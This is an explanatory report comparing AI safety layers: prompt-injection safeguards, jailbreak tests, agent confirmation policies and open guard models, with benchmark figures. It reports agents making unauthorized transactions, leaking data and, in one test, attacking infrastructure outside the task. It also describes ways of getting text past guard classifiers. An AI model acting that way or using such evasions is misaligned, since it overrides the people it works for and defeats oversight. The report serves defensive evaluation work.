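An AI agent that reads web pages or email can encounter prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in the text. Anthropic has separate safeguards against these, and its tests isolate their effect unusually well because they run the same model through the same scenarios with different protections.

In 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and 6.5% of the time with the safeguards then in use. Anthropic considered 6.5% too high and developed updated safeguards, which reduced the rate to 0%. That result is weaker evidence about new attacks, because it comes from the same scenarios in which the problem was found. At launch, Anthropic was still planning to add the updated safeguards to its products.

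The same older safeguards worked far better on Opus 4.8. Without protection, it was about as vulnerable as Mythos 5, at 31.5%, but the safeguards cut its rate to 0.5%. A developer who copied them exactly could therefore get very different results on another model.

Safeguards also added much less where the model was already robust. In coding environments, they reduced the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%. For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking switched off, they reduced it from 17.4% to 4.1%.

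### Access tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak program gives verified security workers wider use of its models for defense. OpenAI compared default access with one tier of the program, Daybreak Blue, on several kinds of cyber work, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real and help defenders decide what to fix first. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of the exploit-writing tasks under default access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 5% and 90%.

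The increase was similar for cyber red-teaming (practice attacks on a system with its owner's permission), from 7.4% to 76.9% for Astra and from 8% to 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Blue does not lift every restriction. Even with that access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

The access tier may change how the model itself behaves, so filters may not account for the whole 90-point difference. OpenAI can make Astra refuse more for risky accounts, and it describes Daybreak Blue as offering "reduced cyber refusals" for the smaller GPT-6 models. OpenAI doesn't separate the filters' effect from the model's, so the comparison measures the access tier as a whole. Someone who added an open filter to a similar model should not expect a gap of the same size.

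The low default scores are also partly a drawback. OpenAI chose these tasks to check that its safeguards still allow useful defensive work, and under default access the safeguards allow very little exploit writing.

The access tier also affects how to interpret capability claims. Before the launch, OpenAI published cyber results for Astra and noted that they reflected Daybreak Blue access. Most customers use a configuration that would do much worse on the same tests.

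### A rule about asking first

Some layers are only a few paragraphs of text. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which lists when they should stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested several models with and without it in simulated workplaces, using vague instructions and confusing permissions to provoke mistakes. The table shows how often each kind of harm occurred.

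| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the model already did much of what the policy requires. The table has no margins of error, and Astra's overall improvement of 0.4 points could be due to chance.

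The policy helped most with transactions, probably because a purchase is an obvious point to pause and check with the user. Data can leak through a step that looks routine, such as attaching the wrong file, and a model that doesn't detect the risk won't pause to check.

This is a clean comparison, since the only stated difference is the policy. A layer's value also depends on the model it is added to. The confirmation policy looks almost useless from Astra's results alone, but a developer running a less careful open-weight model might get a benefit closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

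### DeepSeek with and without its host

Outsiders can rarely switch off a company's layers. DeepSeek is an exception because it runs a chatbot and also releases its models' weights. In January 2025, WIRED magazine tried DeepSeek-R1 in the Chinese company's own app, on another firm's servers and on a WIRED computer. The model began a long answer about how China treats journalists, which the app then replaced with a suggestion to talk about math. Copies outside DeepSeek's control didn't have that filter but still had political biases from their training.

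So DeepSeek had at least two layers of political control, and only one of them disappeared when someone else hosted the model. WIRED's test gave no rates, so we can't tell from it how much each layer blocked. Comparing the app with a local copy can also mislead, because most home computers can't run the full R1, and many people who think they have it are using a smaller model trained on its outputs. Any difference from the app may then come from the weights rather than from the missing layer.

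### Tests of the bare model

OpenAI tested Astra without the outer layers, both against jailbreaks and in its main tests of harmful requests. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help under a fixed set of jailbreaks.

| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
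| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which helps explain GPT-5.6 Sol's extremely poor scores. The test also favors Astra, because nobody had searched for its weak points in the same way. OpenAI reduced one source of bias by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. Astra's lead is still far too large to dismiss, but its size depends heavily on how OpenAI chose the prompts.

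Each attack in a fixed set is also counted only once, while a real attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, as Astra's result on high-risk biology would imply, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. In a finished chatbot, classifiers would have many chances to catch those attempts, and the operator might ban the account before the 25th.

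SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a configuration of Astra with its safeguards in place. According to OpenAI, this configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Refusals rose by about 17 points, compared with roughly 90 points on the biology jailbreaks above. The two tests used different prompts and different standards for what a model should refuse, so the difference between these gains doesn't measure the contribution of the outer layers. But a reader who saw only the bare-model table would have expected a much bigger change in the protected system.

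The same caution applies to tests of what agents do on their own initiative. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted the tempting shortcut of attacking nearby infrastructure outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a similar exercise. It ran the test with safeguards that could observe but not intervene, and says the figures do not describe normal production use. The results are good evidence that Astra is less inclined to cheat in this setting, but we can infer little from them about how often safeguards would have failed to stop a customer's agent.

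For simple harmful requests, a bare-model score is often a reasonable minimum for the finished chatbot, since extra layers mostly block things. But the finished chatbot can also do worse. In Anthropic's child-safety conversations, Sonnet 4.6 handled 92% appropriately through the API and 85% with the claude.ai system prompt. A chatbot that browses the web also faces hidden instructions, which a test of typed prompts doesn't include. Bare-model scores are most useful to developers who plan to build their own stack, who can use them to estimate how much the other layers will have to catch.

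## Which moderation layers have open versions, and how do they work?

Developers building a chatbot on an open-weight model can download components for most of the screening steps that companies have described. Some components have built-in rules, while others apply rules that the developer writes. They also differ in whether they can return a verdict before the chatbot answers, while it is answering, or only after it finishes.

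### Guard models with built-in categories

Llama Guard 4 works like most guard models. It is a language model with 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single GPU. The developer's software fills in a template with the task, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, and the model continues the text. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the first line of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as S1 for violent crimes or S11 for self-harm.

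Llama Guard 4 can check both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. The software has to leave out the reply when checking a user's message, but includes the user's message and the reply when checking a reply. The model also handles images that come with a text prompt, but not images alone, and Meta optimized it for English.

The one-word verdict hides a threshold. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. A developer can ignore the written answer and compare the two logits that matter:

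P(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

Here u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe". If u is 1 and s is 2, the probability of "unsafe" is 27%, so the model would normally write "safe". A developer who blocks every message above 20% would still block this one. Astroware's *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B*, the documentation for a newer guard model, describes calculating the probability from these logits as the fast way to get a verdict. The same method should let developers set their own threshold on any open-weight guard that puts its verdict first.

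WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, classifies prompts and responses and detects whether the chatbot refused. Developers can use the refusal label to count needless refusals. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron Safety Guard V2 is another guard with predefined categories.

A developer who uses a guard model's built-in categories adopts a policy that someone else wrote. Llama Guard's category S6 forbids specialized financial, medical or legal advice, which a pharmacy or a bank might want its chatbot to give. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, has no such category, but it does have one for politically sensitive topics, which covers harmful false information about government actions, historical events and public figures. Replacing one guard with the other therefore changes which content counts as unsafe, as well as how accurately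 it is detected.

Tests clearly show when a guard model's rules differ from those used to label the test set. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that WildGuard agreed well with the labels in Aegis, a public test set, but was far too strict for OpenAI's moderation set. Nvidia's guard, whose developers also created Aegis 2.0, judged responses in that set better than any other model tested.

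The simplest way to adapt a fixed-category guard to different rules is to ignore some of its codes. A pharmacy, for example, could let through anything flagged only as S6. Meta also lets developers rewrite the category descriptions in the template or add their own. This doesn't always work, because the model learned the categories in training and the new text may not override what it learned. In a 2024 forum thread, *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a user reported that the model kept classifying a message as "safe" even though it clearly violated a custom category. That model is two generations old, but developers should still test any changes they make to the categories.

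Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", the last for content that some reasonable policies would consider safe and others unsafe. To find controversial examples, the Qwen team split its training data in half and used each half to train a strict model and a lenient one. Each pair labeled the half it had not seen, and the team marked an example as controversial when the two models disagreed.

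Operators can count content that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On OpenAI's moderation set, switching from strict to loose mode raised the largest Qwen3Guard's F1 score from 68.8% to 81.3%. On Aegis, the same switch lowered it from 91.4% to 76.0%. The weights were the same in both modes, so these differences come entirely from how strictly the operator treats controversial content. Operators still can't use the label to apply a rule that the Qwen team didn't think of, such as a gaming forum's ban on discussing cheats.

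The licenses differ too. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, users must fill in a form and accept the company's own Llama 4 Community License. Qwen3Guard is released under Apache 2.0, a standard license that lets anyone use, modify and deploy the models.

### Judging an answer while the chatbot writes it

A guard that needs the complete answer forces the developer either to show unchecked text or to make the user wait. Running the guard again and again as the answer grows is possible but wasteful. If the software resubmits everything after each new block of 32 tokens, an answer of 1,024 tokens takes 32 checks, and the guard has to process

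32 + 64 + 96 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens

This is 16.5 times the length of the answer.

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model that runs beside the chatbot and receives each token as the chatbot produces it. It processes each token only once. Two small classifiers (heads) use the activations of its last layer. One judges the user's prompt once the prompt is complete, and the other gives the answer a new safety label and harm category at every token.

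These activations come from the guard rather than the chatbot, so the method works even when the developer can't access the chatbot's internals. However, the developer has to run a second model. OpenAI's activation classifiers avoid most of that extra computation by reusing what the chatbot has already computed.

Training such a guard is difficult because people usually label whole answers, while the guard has to learn where an answer becomes harmful. Zhao and colleagues found the turning point automatically:

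1. They cut a harmful answer off after a given token.
2. Several language models continued it from there, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard judged the completed versions.
3. The token became a candidate if at least 85% of those versions were unsafe or controversial.
4. A larger model then judged whether the text up to that token was already unsafe, without guessing what might follow.
5. The answer counted as harmful from the first token that met both conditions.

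Step 4 prevents the guard from reacting too early. If someone has asked for a bomb recipe, most continuations of "Sure, you will need" might be harmful, but those words themselves contain no harmful information.

In testing, the guard flagged an answer only if two tokens in a row looked unsafe or controversial. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, flagging on a single token would wrongly stop 39% of 500-token answers. Requiring two in a row would cut that to about 0.05%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the benefit is smaller.

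The streaming version scored about two points lower than the ordinary one on average because it has to classify an answer before it is complete. Annotators marked the sentence where the harm began in 813 harmful answers, and in 86% of cases the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. A user could therefore still see the start of the harmful sentence. Detection was slower when the text included a model's rambling chain of thought, with about two-thirds of cases caught within 128 tokens.

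Developers decide what happens after a flag. The Qwen team tried a method called CARE, which holds back a buffer of 40 tokens. When the guard finds a problem, the system deletes the recent text and prompts the model to reconsider and try again, up to five times. With the small Qwen3-4B as the chatbot, one judge's estimate of the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and WildGuard's estimate rose from 64.7% to 95.7%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

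*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, which gives every partial answer a risk score based on what is likely to follow. It was trained on continuations that Qwen3Guard had scored, so it probably inherits much of Qwen3Guard's policy. Another streaming guard, SCM, typically uses small probes on hidden states as the text is generated, according to *NExT-Guard* (2026).

### Models that apply the operator's own policy

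Some guard models allow more flexibility than a fixed list of categories. IBM's Granite Guardian has predefined risks, but operators can also write their own criterion. Google's ShieldGemma is less flexible, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) classes it with Llama Guard as a "prebaked" model with built-in definitions of harm. ShieldGemma's developers handle differences between policies partly by adjusting its threshold, which makes the filter stricter or looser about content it already rates as risky but doesn't add a new rule.

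OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was built to follow whatever policy it receives. OpenAI released it as a research preview in October 2025, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are fine-tuned from the company's open-weight gpt-oss models. They work only with text and use the Apache 2.0 license.

The model takes a written policy and the content to classify. It reasons about how the policy applies, then outputs a verdict in a format the operator specifies, such as a 0 or 1, a rule number or a short explanation. The operator can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high. The operator can also change the policy by editing its text, whereas a traditional classifier has to be retrained on new labels.

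OpenAI's guide recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. Vague words such as "usually" make errors more likely. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. It can also apply several policies at once, but accuracy drops slightly with each added policy.

### One policy and one message

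Suppose a pharmacy wants its chatbot to explain medicine labels but not to approve higher doses. A very short policy might look like this:

```
TASK: Decide whether the message breaks this policy.
Return 0 or 1, the rule used and one sentence of explanation.

DEFINITION: The label dose is the dose printed on the package.

VIOLATES (1)
V1: Asks for approval to take more than the label dose.
V2: Asks how to get a prescription drug without a prescription.

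SAFE (0)
A1: Asks what the label means.
A2: Says the writer took too much and asks for help.

If V1 and A2 both apply, A2 wins.

EXAMPLES
"Can I take this with food?" -> 0
"Where can I buy codeine without seeing a doctor?" -> 1
```

A customer writes, "I took three tablets this morning instead of two and feel fine. Can I take three again tonight?"

V1 clearly applies, because the customer wants approval for another high dose. Whether A2 applies is debatable, because the customer admits to taking too much but doesn't ask for help with it. If the model treats A2 as applicable, the last rule produces a 0 and the message goes to the chatbot. Otherwise the verdict is 1, and the pharmacy's software could pass the customer to a pharmacist.

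The model's reasoning should show which reading it used. If it returned 0, the pharmacy could change A2 to "Says the writer took too much and asks what to do about it", then add this message to the examples with the label 1. The model should then return 1 for this message and others like it, without retraining. The staff would still want to rerun their old test messages, since a new rule can change other verdicts.

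Llama Guard 4's default categories would work badly for a pharmacy's chatbot. Category S6 (Specialized Advice) could cover the chatbot's answers to almost every question about medicine, including whether to take a tablet with food. If the pharmacy ignored S6, the guard would have no rule against the chatbot approving a higher dose.

The drawback of gpt-oss-safeguard's flexibility is that the model has no obvious threshold to adjust. The operator can ask for a confidence level, but the model writes a word such as "high", not a measured probability. To make the filter stricter, the operator mostly has to rewrite the rules.

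### How close is it to OpenAI's internal model?

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the model as an open-weight implementation of an approach the company developed for its internal Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that internal model with reinforcement learning on policy-labeling tasks, rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts.

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* goes further, saying that the release gives everyone access to a moderation model "currently used" in important products. ROOST develops open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports separate results for the internal and open models. In a hard test with several policies at once, the internal model got every policy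 right on 52.2% of items, compared with 46.3% for the larger open model. So the open models are closely related to OpenAI's internal safety reasoner but not identical to it. They also lack any improvements OpenAI has made to the internal model since October 2025.

OpenAI recommends putting a faster classifier in front of gpt-oss-safeguard, as it does with its own safety reasoner. OpenAI's first stage used small classifiers, like those in its moderation API, for both biology and self-harm. This is one of the few public details about how OpenAI screens for self-harm. In some cases, the safety reasoner runs while the user is receiving an answer, which avoids a delay but means the system may intervene late.

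Even with this filtering, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches. A small developer who sent every message to gpt-oss-safeguard could easily spend more on moderation than on the chatbot.

OpenAI names two limitations. The first is the time and computing power required. The second is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still be more accurate, so a company with a stable policy and plenty of data may be better off training its own.

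According to the technical report, the model's reasoning can also include made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy it received, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that it applied the rules correctly. This weakens one of the main arguments for using a guard model that explains its decisions, although the explanations still help staff find ambiguous rules.

The model may also be easier to manipulate than the one it came from. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could trick a model into saying "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the gpt-oss model of the same size. For the larger pair, the rates were 73% and 78%. These tests used the models as chatbots, which is not how OpenAI intends gpt-oss-safeguard to be used. But guard models also process hostile text, and someone could end a harmful message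 with an instruction to classify it as safe, so it would be useful for operators to include such messages in their own tests.

### Open rebuilds of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published its method for turning written rules into a classifier, but not the classifiers themselves. Several open projects have rebuilt parts of the system.

The most complete open version is HaloGuard 1.0, a pair of guard models from Astroware with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight implementation of Anthropic's approach. HaloGuard's constitution has 46 files, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Language models used the constitution to generate most of a dataset of about 1.26 million prompts, of which about 1.23 million were for training.

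To reduce false alarms, Astroware generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary as the harmful ones in every subcategory. For example, a request for help with arson and a fire investigator's question about detecting accelerants might both mention accelerants. These harmless prompts make up 48% of the data, and harmful prompts make up 35%. Training on both should teach the classifier to recognize what someone wants instead of reacting to alarming words.

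The training itself was cheap. It took 8 hours for the smaller model and 31 hours for the larger one on two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Those figures exclude writing the constitution and generating and translating the data, which probably cost more.

HaloGuard reproduces Anthropic's method for creating training data but only one part of its defenses. It classifies prompts, not answers, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. It also has no exchange classifier or probes. Its constitution covers far more subjects than Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but its main test results come from seven public benchmarks. These can't show whether a determined attacker would find a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic's human red-teaming was meant to test.

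Its performance also varies a lot by language. In a multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger model did slightly better, at 60.7% and 52.6%. The training data covers 46 languages, but Astroware attributes these errors to thin data for the Indic and Southeast Asian ones. A filter that blocks most harmless messages would be of little use to an operator in India or Thailand.

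For long inputs, HaloGuard can divide the text into overlapping windows and flag the whole input if any window looks unsafe. With 4,096-token windows starting every 2,048 tokens, a 10,000-token document takes about four checks. This prevents harmless text around a dangerous passage from diluting its score, as Google's MultiMax probe also does. A harmful request spread thinly over several windows could still get through.

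jang1563, in *Constitutional BioGuard v4*, applies a similar idea to biology alone. This classifier has just 184 million parameters and was trained with a 56-rule biosafety constitution. It judges a question together with its answer, so in that respect it is closer than HaloGuard to Anthropic's exchange classifier. The developer withheld version 5 because it fixed one artificial failure but missed too much harmful biology.

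In *constitutional bioguard response*, the same developer warns that a companion model for judging responses doesn't reliably distinguish biology from other subjects, that a smaller open model outperforms it, and that changing a few characters can get text past it. These warnings make the project more useful for research, but the model shouldn't be the only protection against biological misuse.

Superagent's *Open Constitution* rebuilds the probes instead. By default, it trains a linear probe on one layer of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open-weight model from Google, using 20,000 examples from publicly available safety data. While the model writes, the software uses the probe to score its activations every few tokens and averages the scores over a short stretch. Depending on the average, it continues, pauses, sends the answer for another check, or refuses.

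The labels describe the chatbot's behavior, not the user's intent, so a dangerous question followed by a safe refusal counts as safe. This should keep the probe from flagging every refusal. Despite its name, the project does not generate its training data from a constitution. Superagent lists building a serious policy dataset as a next step.

The probe is also much simpler than Anthropic's. It is trained on the activations at the last token of each exchange, without Anthropic's special training methods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that probes got worse as they used fewer layers, so a single-layer probe is likely to be a weak version of the original. Superagent calls the project a research prototype, reports no test results, and warns that the probe can't replace a real exchange classifier, which Anthropic uses as a second stage.

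*LLM Guardrails Probing* provides ready-made probes for several small models from the Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron families, but these too are research artifacts. Anthropic noted in early work that its own probes needed more testing against attackers who adapt to the defense, and that caution applies even more strongly to these simpler probes.

### Frameworks that connect the parts

A guard model only produces a verdict, so other software has to control when it runs and what happens with the result. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets a developer list the checks to run on the user's message, on retrieved documents and on the chatbot's answer. Two chatbots that use the same toolkit may have very different protection, depending on which models run the checks.

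LlamaFirewall is more specialized, and its checks are mainly for AI agents. It includes Llama Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small classifiers that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page recommends the smaller one, with 22 million parameters, to developers who have little computing power and need only English, though it stops slightly fewer attacks. Both classifiers look for attempts to subvert the model rather than for harmful subjects, so developers would use Llama Guard to catch a plainly worded request for a weapon.

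Superagent's open framework for agents checks prompts, tool calls and responses against written policies, then blocks, changes or logs whatever breaks them, according to Help Net Security's *Superagent*. Checking tool calls matters because an agent can do damage without writing a harmful sentence, for example by deleting the wrong files.

Guard models expect different templates and return different outputs, so comparing them normally means writing new code for each. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail lets developers switch guards by changing one name, according to *Introducing any-guardrail*. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page says the tool supports Llama Guard 3 but deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4, which needs extra software for images.

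A shared interface can also make the guards look more alike than they are. For example, two guards may both return "valid" for a message even though one has no rule on its subject. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that a mismatch between a guard's categories and a company's needs is a common complaint.

ROOST's main contribution here is Osprey, an open-source rules engine and investigation tool. Osprey checks events as they happen against fixed rules, which can look for a keyword match or an unusual pattern in an account's metadata. OpenAI's guide suggests calling gpt-oss-safeguard from Osprey only when those rules leave a case unclear. Osprey then records the rule that triggered the call, the policy category the model returned and the model's explanation, so staff can check the decision if a user complains. ROOST also runs an online community where people share advice and test results on open moderation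 models.

### Closed layers and their nearest open versions

Most of the open versions copy a closed layer's design or do the same job in another way. Only LlamaFirewall, from Meta, is the company's own component.

| Closed layer | Nearest open version | Degree of replication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fast topic classifiers | A small guard model, such as HaloGuard 1.0 (0.8B) | Same job, different method: it screens for harm instead of topic |
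| OpenAI's safety reasoner | gpt-oss-safeguard | Same design and similar scores on two public tests, but without OpenAI's current policies |
| OpenAI's activation classifiers for streamed answers | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Same job, different method: it uses a second model's activations |
| OpenAI's misalignment monitor for agents | LlamaFirewall's check for agents that stray from their task | Same job; similarity of design unknown |
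| Anthropic's constitution-trained prompt classifier | HaloGuard 1.0 | Same design, with different rules and data |
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | Constitutional BioGuard v4 | Similar design, for biology only |
| Anthropic's and Google's probes | Open Constitution | Much simpler design, with no reported test results |
| Cascades at all three companies | Osprey or custom code that calls gpt-oss-safeguard | Same design, but the developer has to choose the first stage and its threshold |
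| Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model | A routing rule added to any guard model | Same design, if the developer also runs a less capable model |
| Meta's LlamaFirewall | LlamaFirewall | Same component, though Meta's settings may differ |

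## How do open guard models score against closed ones on the same tests?

In most published tests, the best open guard models beat closed services by a wide margin, but their lead varies a great deal from test to test and disappears on some. The closed services are nearly always moderation APIs, the hosted classifiers that companies offer to developers, which may differ from the classifiers in the companies' own chatbots. The independent studies did not test the classifiers inside ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so beating OpenAI's moderation API doesn't show that an open model beats the classifiers inside ChatGPT.

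### Rules for banks, lawyers and social networks

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the widest comparison, with 19 guardrails. They gathered more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including social networks' guidelines, financial regulators' reports and bar associations' guidance, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They then had language models with little or no safety training write examples that broke each rule, and produced safe examples on the same topics. The dataset has over 100,000 examples, about half of them safe. The table shows F1 scores for eight of the guardrails in five areas.

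| Guardrail | Type | Messaging and posting platforms | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | Open | 71.1% | 90.4% | 80.2% | 63.8% | 85.0% |
| WildGuard | Open | 76.0% | 86.5% | 76.4% | 55.0% | 80.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Open | 62.1% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 39.0% | 83.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Open | 38.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 25.3% | 51.3% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | Closed model | 76.8% | 85.9% | 71.0% | 49.0% | 83.9% |
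| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Closed service | 39.1% | 64.1% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 80.2% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Closed service | 22.0% | 16.6% | 8.9% | 0.3% | 59.1% |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | Closed service | 20.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.3% |

Neither open nor closed models consistently scored higher, though OpenAI's and Microsoft's services did very badly. LLM Guard, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its judge, had the best F1 in all three social media areas. Amazon's closed service beat the open Llama Guard 4 in seven of the study's 12 areas. ShieldGemma, an open model, scored close to zero in finance and law.

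F1 scores need careful reading on a test like this, because a filter that flagged everything would score 66.7%, with 100% recall and 50% precision. Llama Guard 4 beats that score in only one of the five columns, although an operator could actually use it, unlike a filter that blocks every message.

The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 between 46% and 52% in every area, and only about half of what it flagged was unsafe, which is what random guessing would achieve. Kang and colleagues cite it as evidence that small guards can match large ones, because its average F1 was higher than the 8-billion-parameter version's (48.5% against 42.3%). This is weak evidence, because the larger model's average was low largely because it flagged too little. On messaging and posting platforms, about 80% of what the larger model flagged was unsafe.

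Rankings also change when someone attacks the guards. The team took examples that five leading guardrails had all flagged and added text designed to get them past the guardrails. The attacks succeeded 20% of the time against WildGuard and 93% against Granite Guardian 5B, which had the higher F1 in seven of the 12 areas before the attacks. This test did not include the moderation APIs.

The study's main limitation is that language models wrote its examples, which may be tidier than what real users type. Most of the policies also come from Western institutions and global platforms.

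The moderation APIs did even worse on specialist language. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. In one prompt, a user asks how to obscure high "haircuts" when valuing assets. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the user wants help hiding risk. On prompts, OpenAI's moderation API had an F1 of 0.5% and Microsoft's service 14.1%, while WildGuard reached 84.4% and the paper's own open model, also called ExpGuard, 93.3%. On answers, the two services scored 0.6% and 2.6%, WildGuard 77.4% and ExpGuard 92.7%.

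These near-zero scores mostly reflect what the services are designed to flag. Moderation APIs look mainly for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, and a polite question about asset values contains none of these. A bank shouldn't rely on such a service to catch fraud, but the scores don't show that it does its intended job badly.

ExpGuard's training data also explains its lead over WildGuard, because that data came from the same process as the test. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialist examples from the training data, ExpGuard's F1 fell to 85.3%, about level with WildGuard's. Three commercial language models assigned the labels, which further limits the comparison. Co-authors with banking experience checked the finance labels and agreed closely with the models, but nobody with equivalent expertise checked the medical and legal labels.

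### The same guards in the opposite order

The team also ran the guards on public test sets. The table gives F1 scores for prompts on four of them, plus the average of the first three.

| Guard | ToxicChat | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Average of the three | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 70.7% | 94.5% | 88.7% | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| ExpGuard | 74.7% | 92.9% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 77.3% |
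| Llama Guard 3 | 53.7% | 88.4% | 77.0% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 67.0% | 80.8% | 51.4% | 66.4% | 79.2% |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | 57.6% | 67.1% | 31.7% | 52.1% | 80.6% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 25.4% | 57.6% | 12.1% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

The last column nearly reverses the order. Microsoft's service comes first and WildGuard last, and OpenAI's API goes from far behind to roughly level with the leaders. OpenAI published the test set in that column with its 2022 moderation paper, and the labels follow OpenAI's rules, which gave its API an advantage. WildGuard flags content that those rules allow, which lowers its precision. WildGuardTest favors broader filters because it includes jailbreaks and requests for harmful help, many of which needn't contain a hateful or violent word. It also comes from the same institute as WildGuard.

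OpenAI's API had the highest F1 of any system, 84.1%, on the answers in Aegis 2.0, Nvidia's test set. This reversal is harder to explain, because the API scored no more than 37.1% on the other public sets of answers. The high score may be due to a quirk of the data or an error.

*AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard model, explains that models and datasets define their safety categories in incompatible ways. Its evaluation therefore compares only broad verdicts, such as safe or unsafe. This puts every guard's score on the same scale, but two guards can still get different scores because their safety rules differ.

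Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses the first three sets in the table, with 7,232 prompts in total. It compares OpenAI's omni-moderation with newer open guards, including Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard and several of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Its main measure, shown in the table's fifth column, is the average F1 across the three sets. It also reports recall, latency and specificity (the share of safe prompts that a guard allows).

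The fifth column covers an older group of models and is the nearest printed equivalent to Artificial Analysis's scores, which are presented as interactive charts. OpenAI's row may understate omni-moderation's performance, because Choi and colleagues cite OpenAI's original moderation paper for that row and so may have tested its older text-only model. That model scored below omni-moderation in all 12 areas in Kang and colleagues' tests.

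Nvidia was a partner in the Artificial Analysis study and made at least four of the models in it, though Artificial Analysis says it ran the analysis independently. A bigger problem is that the models followed different rules, as shown by the prompts, all of which Artificial Analysis published. The testers gave gpt-oss-safeguard, which needs a written policy, one that explicitly allows a steamy scene between consenting adults. Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard kept its built-in list, which forbids sexual content and profanity. If a dataset's labelers counted crude or explicit text as toxic, gpt-oss-safeguard would lose points for following its instructions.

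The study scored only prompts, so it doesn't show how well the guards catch a harmful answer to an innocent question. Its latency figures also favor the open models, because Artificial Analysis ran those models on powerful data-center GPUs and timed them on the same machine, while omni-moderation's time included network travel to and from OpenAI's servers. A developer with cheaper hardware might find the hosted service faster.

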